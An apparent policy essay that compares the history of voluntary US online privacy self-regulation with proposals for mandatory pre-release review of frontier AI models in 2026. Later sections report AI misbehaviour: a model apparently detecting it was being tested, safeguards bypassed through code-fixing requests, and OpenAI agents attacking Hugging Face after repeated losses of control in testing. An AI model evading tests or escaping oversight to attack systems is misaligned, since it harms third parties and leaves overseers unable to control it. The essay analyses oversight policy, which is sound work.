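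A privacy policy is easy to write, and anyone can see whether a site has one, but finding out whether it protects anybody takes much more work. In the 2000 random sample, 62% of sites had a policy. Among sites that collected identifying information, only 41% met the tests for notice and choice, and 20% also met the tests for access and security. Even the 20% reflects a lenient standard, since a site earned credit for access if it let people update an email address, and for security if it made a single statement about it. The staff judged only what sites said, so a site could pass without keeping its promises.

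Sites were worst at disclosing cookies placed by outside companies, a practice that visitors could hardly see. Outside companies tried to place these small files, which can help track a person from one site to another, at 57% of the sites in the random sample. Most of the cookies came from advertising networks. Only 22% of the sites involved told visitors about them.

Some policies were also hard to understand. One company invited customers to email it if they wanted its messages, then in the next sentence told them to email if they did not.

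The law gave companies a reason to keep their privacy policies vague, because a strict promise carried a legal risk that a vague one avoided. The FTC could act against a company for deceiving people about its use of data, as it did against the web host GeoCities in 1998, but it generally could not require a company to have a privacy policy. Large AI developers have a similar reason to be vague when they write the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 makes binding, so the number of published frameworks is a poor measure of how safely the companies work.

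### The change of course in 2001

Members of Congress introduced several privacy bills after the FTC's request, but WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law* noted that the commerce secretary and the head of the Federal Communications Commission doubted the need for a law. None of the bills passed. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Muris, dropped the request. "At this time, we need more law enforcement, not more laws," he said in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (Muris, 2001). He planned to increase the agency's privacy resources by half and hold companies to their promises.

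Timothy Muris's best argument drew on an existing law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which required financial companies to send their customers privacy notices. He said it had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". Evidently, a mandate could produce paperwork as uninformative as any voluntary policy. He also saw little reason to regulate websites but not offline businesses, and he wanted better evidence on costs and benefits.

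Muris used the surveys less carefully. He contrasted 1998, when 2% of all sites had privacy notices, with 2000, when virtually all of the most popular sites did. Among the most popular sites alone, the share rose from 44% to 97%. He did not mention that fewer than half of those sites had met all four principles.

Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked* reported that privacy groups and some of the FTC chief's fellow commissioners replied that his decision would penalise companies that had already adopted fair practices. A company that limited its use of data still had to compete with others that did not. AI developers that hold back a model have the same complaint.

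Muris was more willing to replace the voluntary scheme for avoiding unwanted sales calls. People had to tell each company not to call or join the direct marketing industry's own list, so he proposed a legally binding national list. It opened in June 2003, and people had registered more than 50 million telephone numbers by October.

The FTC did not repeat its website survey, but the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a think tank with industry funding, repeated much of it in December 2001. It found that the busiest sites were collecting less personal information and allowing fewer third-party cookies. This supports Swindle's view that the market was improving, though online advertising had slumped between the surveys, which gave companies less use for the data.

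### The advertising networks and the data brokers

Advertising networks placed many of the cookies the FTC had found and used them to choose adverts for each person. The networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) at an FTC workshop in 1999. Members promised to let people opt out of this targeting, but they recorded the choice in another cookie, so anyone who deleted all their cookies also deleted the opt-out.

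The World Privacy Forum (2007), a campaign group, used archived copies of the scheme's website to count its members. It found 12 in November 2000, five a year later, and only two in 2002 and 2003. The NAI then added associate members, who did not have to follow its rules and who outnumbered the full members by 2005. Enforcement also became harder to follow, because TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices and handled complaints for the NAI, published less and less about those complaints and stopped reporting on them separately in 2006. TRUSTe had itself been an associate member for a year.

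The group emphasises that the FTC approved the scheme, but the FTC never thought it was enough. *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements*, a study of a later advertising scheme, recounts that in July 2000 the agency called the principles "solid" but still recommended a law. Fading pressure from the FTC also cannot explain all of the fall in membership, which coincided with the dot-com crash, when several advertising networks closed or merged.

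The revival fits the regulatory explanation better. After the FTC took up the subject again, the NAI issued new principles in 2008 and its membership grew. CDT's *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur* quotes FTC commissioner Jon Leibowitz, who warned the industry a few months later that this could be its "last clear chance" to show that self-regulation worked.

Data brokers formed a similar body, the Individual Reference Services Group, in 1997. Its 14 members, including the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and Trans Union, sold information used to identify or find people. They agreed to limit the sale of non-public information and to undergo yearly reviews. The group closed in September 2001, saying that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act now regulated this information. Gellman and Dixon (2011), in *Many Failures*, a history for the World Privacy Forum, call that explanation deceptive. They argue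 that the Act did not cover the group's members, had passed almost two years earlier, and served as a "fig leaf" for companies that no longer feared regulation.

Court records suggest that the explanation was at least partly true. The group had sued the FTC over rules under the Act that restricted the sale of names, addresses and Social Security numbers taken from credit files. A federal court ruled against the group in April 2001, and companies had to comply from July. The group closed two months later, after these binding rules had replaced part of its work. But the rules did not cover some of what its members sold, such as information from public records, and no voluntary scheme remained to cover it.

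Gellman and Dixon have stronger evidence for the general pattern. The Privacy Leadership Initiative, a group of large companies that announced a campaign costing at least $30 million, lasted about two years. The Online Privacy Alliance did little after 2001, and the Better Business Bureau's certification scheme stopped taking applications in 2007.

TRUSTe survived, but its seal was a weak guide to quality. In a 2006 analysis quoted by Gellman and Dixon, Ben Edelman found that 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy by an independent rating, compared with 2.5% of other sites. This may be because dubious companies had more reason to seek a seal. In 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. An outside auditor can fail to keep its commitments, just as the companies it checks can.

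### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting intended to let people opt out of tracking across the whole web. When a user turned it on, the browser added a signal to every request it sent, indicating that the user did not want to be tracked. The signal could not block tracking, so it worked only if companies chose to honor it.

In 2010 FTC staff supported a Do Not Track setting for browsers and suggested that either a law or "robust, enforceable self-regulation" could implement it. The main browsers soon offered the setting. In February 2012 the leading advertising associations promised at the White House to honour the signal it sends, and a working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards, tried to define what honouring it would require.

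Companies never agreed on what the Do Not Track signal should require. Advertisers wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measuring their audience, while privacy advocates wanted most collection to stop. When Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default, advertisers refused to honour it, arguing that a default did not express a user's choice. Their main association left the working group writing the standard in 2013, and the group closed in January 2019 without a final version. Apple removed the setting from its browser that year because websites could use it to help recognise users.

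Websites faced incentives resembling a prisoner's dilemma. A site that obeyed the Do Not Track signal lost advertising income, while a competitor that ignored it lost almost nothing, because users could not tell which sites obeyed.

### Growth and the cost of privacy law

In 2000, the FTC's majority warned that online shopping would not reach its full potential without a privacy law. Defenders of self-regulation can point out that this was too pessimistic. Estimates of American online retail sales in 1999 ranged from $20 billion to $33 billion, and sales now exceed $1 trillion a year without such a law. Free search, email and social networks also grew on advertising that relied on personal data. This growth counts against the claim that the industry needed a privacy law to win customers, though it does not show that a modest law would have prevented the growth.

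Europe provides better evidence of regulation's drawbacks. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied the Google Play store in a 2022 paper and found that the GDPR led about a third of apps to leave, while the number of new apps fell by about half. They concluded that consumers had lost valuable innovations, though some of the missing apps may have misused data.

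The GDPR also seems to have helped large companies, at least at first. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% in its first week. Websites tended to drop smaller suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated by the standard index. Their use of suppliers had recovered by the end of 2018.

People used their new rights under the GDPR. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied data from a company that tracked visitors to travel websites, and found that the company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers after the law took effect. The remaining consumers were easier to follow over time and more valuable to advertisers, which offset some of the industry's loss.

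A legal duty did not solve the measurement problem, because consent pop-ups, like privacy policies before them, were easy to see but also easy to make meaningless. In 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues reported that only 11.8% of 680 popular British websites using the leading consent pop-ups met minimal requirements based on European law. Many sites made refusing harder than accepting or ticked boxes in advance.

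These costs may not carry over to AI. The GDPR applies to small shops and app makers as well as to Google, while the strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act would fall on a few developers with billions of dollars in revenue.

### The law since then

Europe never relied on self-regulation as heavily as the United States did. It had a data protection directive from 1995, which the GDPR replaced with stronger rights and penalties. From 2004, California required commercial websites that collected Californians' data to post a privacy policy, which most busy sites already did. Its Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, also lets people see their data, have it deleted and forbid its sale.

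The state also gave legal force to the Global Privacy Control, a successor to the Do Not Track browser signal. Companies covered by California's law must treat it as a request not to sell or share the user's data. The cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle charges that included ignoring the signal. From January 2027, browser makers must offer Californians a setting that sends such a signal. Data brokers have had no comparable scheme of their own since 2001. They must register with the state, and since August 2026 they have had to act on deletion requests that people send to all of them at once.

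Congress has still not passed the general law that the FTC requested in 2000. A House committee approved one by 53 to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it, partly because members disagreed about whether it should override state laws such as California's. Federal statutes protect particular kinds of data, including children's, medical and financial information. For most other commercial uses of personal data, the FTC still relies on the same general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices that it had in 1998, when it first counted privacy policies.

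## Whether mandatory review would do better

The labs' restraint in 2026 is weak evidence that developers in general will behave well, but that does not make mandatory review a good policy. Mandates can fail too. Most of the consent pop-ups that researchers checked did not comply with Europe's privacy law. Reviewers also make mistakes, cost money and answer to politicians. The case for mandatory review depends on whether reviewers would do better than companies deciding for themselves.

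A mandate would at least cover every developer in the country, including those that make exceptions to their own rules. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Under mandatory review, xAI would have had to persuade someone outside the company, though a reviewer might have accepted its explanation.

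A reviewer also has no product to sell, though independence does not guarantee a better answer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Amazon's researchers still found a way around them within days of the release.

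A developer would also lose less by holding back a dangerous model if a binding decision required its competitors to hold back similar ones, though developers abroad could still release theirs.

### A rough calculation

Suppose developers stop 90% of dangerous models by themselves and reviewers catch half of the rest. The share of dangerous models that reach the public then falls from 10% to 5%. In general, if developers stop a share *d* and reviewers catch a share *r* of what remains, the share missed is

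(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)

In practice, developers and reviewers could both catch fewer dangerous models. The models that developers miss are presumably the hardest to recognise, and reviewers who run the same tests will tend to miss them too. If reviewers catch only 20% of them, the share of dangerous models that get through falls only from 10% to 8%. Developers might also take less care if someone else is checking. If they stopped only 80% of dangerous models and reviewers caught half of the rest, 10% would still get through, the same share as without review.

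Review also delays every safe model. Suppose, for illustration, that each delay lasts 30 days and costs the developer and its customers $20 million. With the original figures of 90% and one half, the cost of catching one dangerous model depends heavily on how common such models are.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Safe models delayed for each dangerous one caught | Cost of those delays |
|---|---|---|
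| 1% | 1,980 | $39.6 billion |
| 10% | 180 | $3.6 billion |
| 50% | 20 | $0.4 billion |

If one model in ten is dangerous, the dangerous releases that review prevents would have to average more than $3.6 billion in damage for review to pay for itself. A successful attack on banks or hospitals might well do more damage than that. But when dangerous models are rare, catching each one becomes extremely expensive, so a law requiring review of a few models with worrying abilities makes more sense than one covering every new version of a chatbot. Delays also cost less if reviewers work while the developer is still running its own tests.

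### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

Daniel Lyons follows Bronwyn Howell in doubting that anyone can estimate such probabilities, so he would probably reject this calculation and see any certificate of safety as false reassurance.

A good deal of evidence supports this view. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are not yet any metrics for loss of control or a body of certified assessors, and expects developing them to take years. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass. When the British testers evaluated GPT-6 Astra, it often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which suggests that even a well-designed test can mislead.

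Reviewers could be given the power to block a model on evidence of danger without having to certify that any model is safe. Tests can support this power more easily than a rule that every model must be proven safe, because they are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, reviewers know that it can. A failed attempt doesn't show that it can't, since the model may have needed better instructions or may have behaved differently because it recognised the test.

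The objection also weakens the case for relying on the companies, because they use much the same tests. If the tests were worthless, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had little reason to hold back some models, and the public could take little comfort from their decisions about the rest. Review could still give false reassurance, since a bank might relax its own precautions because a model had passed.

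### Cost and delay

Some of the cost of a review is the same for small and large developers. If preparing for review cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales but 10% for one with $500 million, the threshold for the strictest duties in California's SB 53. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that hold back smaller competitors. In August, OpenAI argued that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026). This is consistent with wanting to hold back competitors, but also with sincerely wanting stricter rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

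Legislators can exempt small developers, as the main federal proposals do, or charge for reviews in proportion to revenue. But an exempt company may also build a dangerous model, and more small companies will be able to as training becomes cheaper. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover such a company, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the threshold applied.

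Delay worries even some supporters of review. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) think early government access is worth its drawbacks, but they accept that companies that take part will release models later than those that don't. They doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could handle a rush of models, and cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six. The center's budget is $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million to carry out its duties under the administration's AI plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

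Congress could fix this part of the problem by closing the $69 million annual shortfall, which is less than the cost of delaying four models in the calculation above. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that the FDA spends largely on reviewers, in return for target dates for its decisions. AI developers could pay similar fees, but reviewers would be harder to hire because the labs compete for the same experts.

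### Drugs and aircraft

Advocates of mandatory review often cite medicines and aeroplanes, but its opponents can find examples in both industries too. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the evidence of its safety seemed inadequate to her. The drug was already on sale in Europe, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. The manufacturer had wanted to sell it in the United States, so it mattered that someone independent judged the evidence.

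Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new rules had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably more effective. Later researchers compared the United States with Britain and attributed part of the decline to other causes, since the number of new drugs had fallen there too. Patients who die waiting for a drug are harder to identify than patients harmed by a bad one, so an agency has reason to be too cautious.

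Mandatory review can also be too lax, as it was for the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flawed flight-control software pushed their noses down. Congress then tightened the agency's supervision of such employees. Review can become a formality when an agency depends on the company for its expertise, and this is a serious danger in AI. But the agency had the power to ground the whole fleet, and it did so after the crashes.

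Neither system would transfer easily to AI. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, whereas developers keep changing their models and the tools around them. Drug companies also spend years on clinical trials before they apply. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, so if an American review took a year, a downloadable equivalent might be available before the review ended. Reviews of AI models would have to be much faster, and therefore less thorough, and regulators would need to keep monitoring the models afterwards.

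### The executive order of 2 June

Another objection to mandatory review is political favouritism, which more money and better tests would not prevent. An official who can block a model can punish a company for its politics and spare one that has made donations. There was some evidence on this in 2026, when the Trump administration gained considerable control over releases without a law.

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models in May. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. Some in the industry feared that a voluntary system would turn into licensing and help China catch up. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Sacks dropped his opposition after officials cut the review period from 90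 days to 30.

On 2 June, Trump signed the shorter version, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme.

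The order doesn't say what happens if the government has not finished its tests after 30 days, or if it disagrees with the developer about the results. The Brennan Center notes that the developer could apparently release the model anyway, but might face retaliation. A law mandating review would have to settle this. An understaffed agency would let through models it had never examined if a missed deadline counted as approval, and would keep safe models off the market if it counted as refusal.

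### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government imposed export controls on 12 June, before the scheme existed. These barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the company could not check its customers' nationality, it had to switch both models off for everyone.

The government's letter imposing the controls gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if all frontier developers had to recall models over so narrow a weakness, new releases would essentially stop. This account comes from a company defending its own product, but the government published no evidence to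 check it against.

On 26 June the administration let more than 100 approved companies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity (Rinehart 2026, *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*). Fable 5 came back with stricter filters, which passed more requests to weaker models.

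The intervention may have corrected a mistake by Anthropic and its outside testers, or it may have kept a useful product off the market for 18 days over a trivial flaw. Outsiders can't tell which, because no official had to publish a finding.

In late June, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. About 20 approved partners got the model first, and OpenAI released it widely in July. Sam Altman called the negotiations "a very productive process". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, so nobody in government had formally taken responsibility for delaying most customers' access.

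### Informal control compared with a law

Many people in the industry disliked this arrangement more than the regulation they had campaigned against. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) cites executives who told Politico that the administration's improvised approach was more damaging than anything proposed under President Biden. They were also afraid to press the White House for clear rules in case it retaliated. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, blamed the problems on the administration's earlier dismissal of the risks, which he said had left it without the experts or preparation it needed.

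Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute has accused the FDA of ordering extra drug reviews for political reasons, yet he thinks informal control can be worse. Under a law passed by Congress, an agency would have to give public reasons for its decision, and the company could appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately for the return of its models. Londoño argues that the administration can use any available legal tool and that there is no settled way to dispute its actions.

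Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion by imagining a country with a large drug industry but no FDA. A company there chooses to restrict a risky new drug, then releases it widely without using the government's voluntary testing scheme. A few patients are hospitalized, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country has gone from hardly any regulation to a ban that nobody knows how to lift. The real FDA can't act like this, because the law limits its reasons for refusing a drug and requires it to explain them in writing.

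In Hyperdimensional, Ball wants Congress to pass a law that restrains both the industry and the government. He would let politicians decide questions of fairness, such as whether Anthropic may secretly make a model less helpful to some users. But White House officials lack the time and expertise to judge how serious a flaw in a safeguard is, and their dislike of a company may bias their judgment. He would leave such questions to competing private bodies under public supervision, an idea he takes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Competition might make these bodies improve their tests faster, but it might also reward the most lenient ones, as critics of Anthropic's draft bill feared.

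These arguments compare a law with informal control. They don't settle whether either is better than trusting the companies, though that may not be a realistic option. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a threat arrived and probably go too far. The export controls followed 17 days later. An administration that had promised to leave the industry alone intervened once it became alarmed, and a future one probably would too.

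A law would make favouritism easier to challenge, but it would not remove politics, because the president would still choose the people who run the agency. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, the company had a formal decision to contest, and a federal judge concluded that the decision was an unconstitutional abuse of power.

### Enforcing California's SB 53

The first year of California's SB 53 shows how much a law depends on enforcement, and how a company that writes its own rules can benefit from unclear wording. In February the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model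 lacked the latter. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

The watchdog's September allegation concerned a clearer promise. In May OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

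OpenAI was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it considered the newer document an explanation of how its practices met specific regulations. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI's agents had demonstrated that danger when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

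Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was already investigating that attack and monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. News reports of the lawsuit did not mention any penalty for the missing risk tiers.

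The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. OpenAI had also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company spokesperson, quoted in Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, objected that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

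Lyons could cite this case in his favour, since California did not need a special AI law to sue OpenAI. But the state sued four months after the attack and was still struggling to find out what had happened. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A reviewer with a legal right to examine models and test records would have less need to ask the company for information. Without both that right and the staff to use it, the government would rely largely on what companies chose to disclose, even under a strict law.

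### Early signs from Europe

The European Commission's full enforcement powers over newer models are only four months old, so it is too early to judge their effect. But the attack on Hugging Face has exposed a possible gap in the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the attack may fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure and the agents damaged no physical objects, which is what "property" seems to mean in this part of the law.

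The Commission has recognised that the definition suits finished AI products better than frontier models, and has tried to work around the problem in its guidelines. Companies have reason to follow the guidelines because the Commission enforces the Act, but they cannot change the Act's text. A developer that disagreed with the guidelines could still ask the EU's courts to decide what it had to report.
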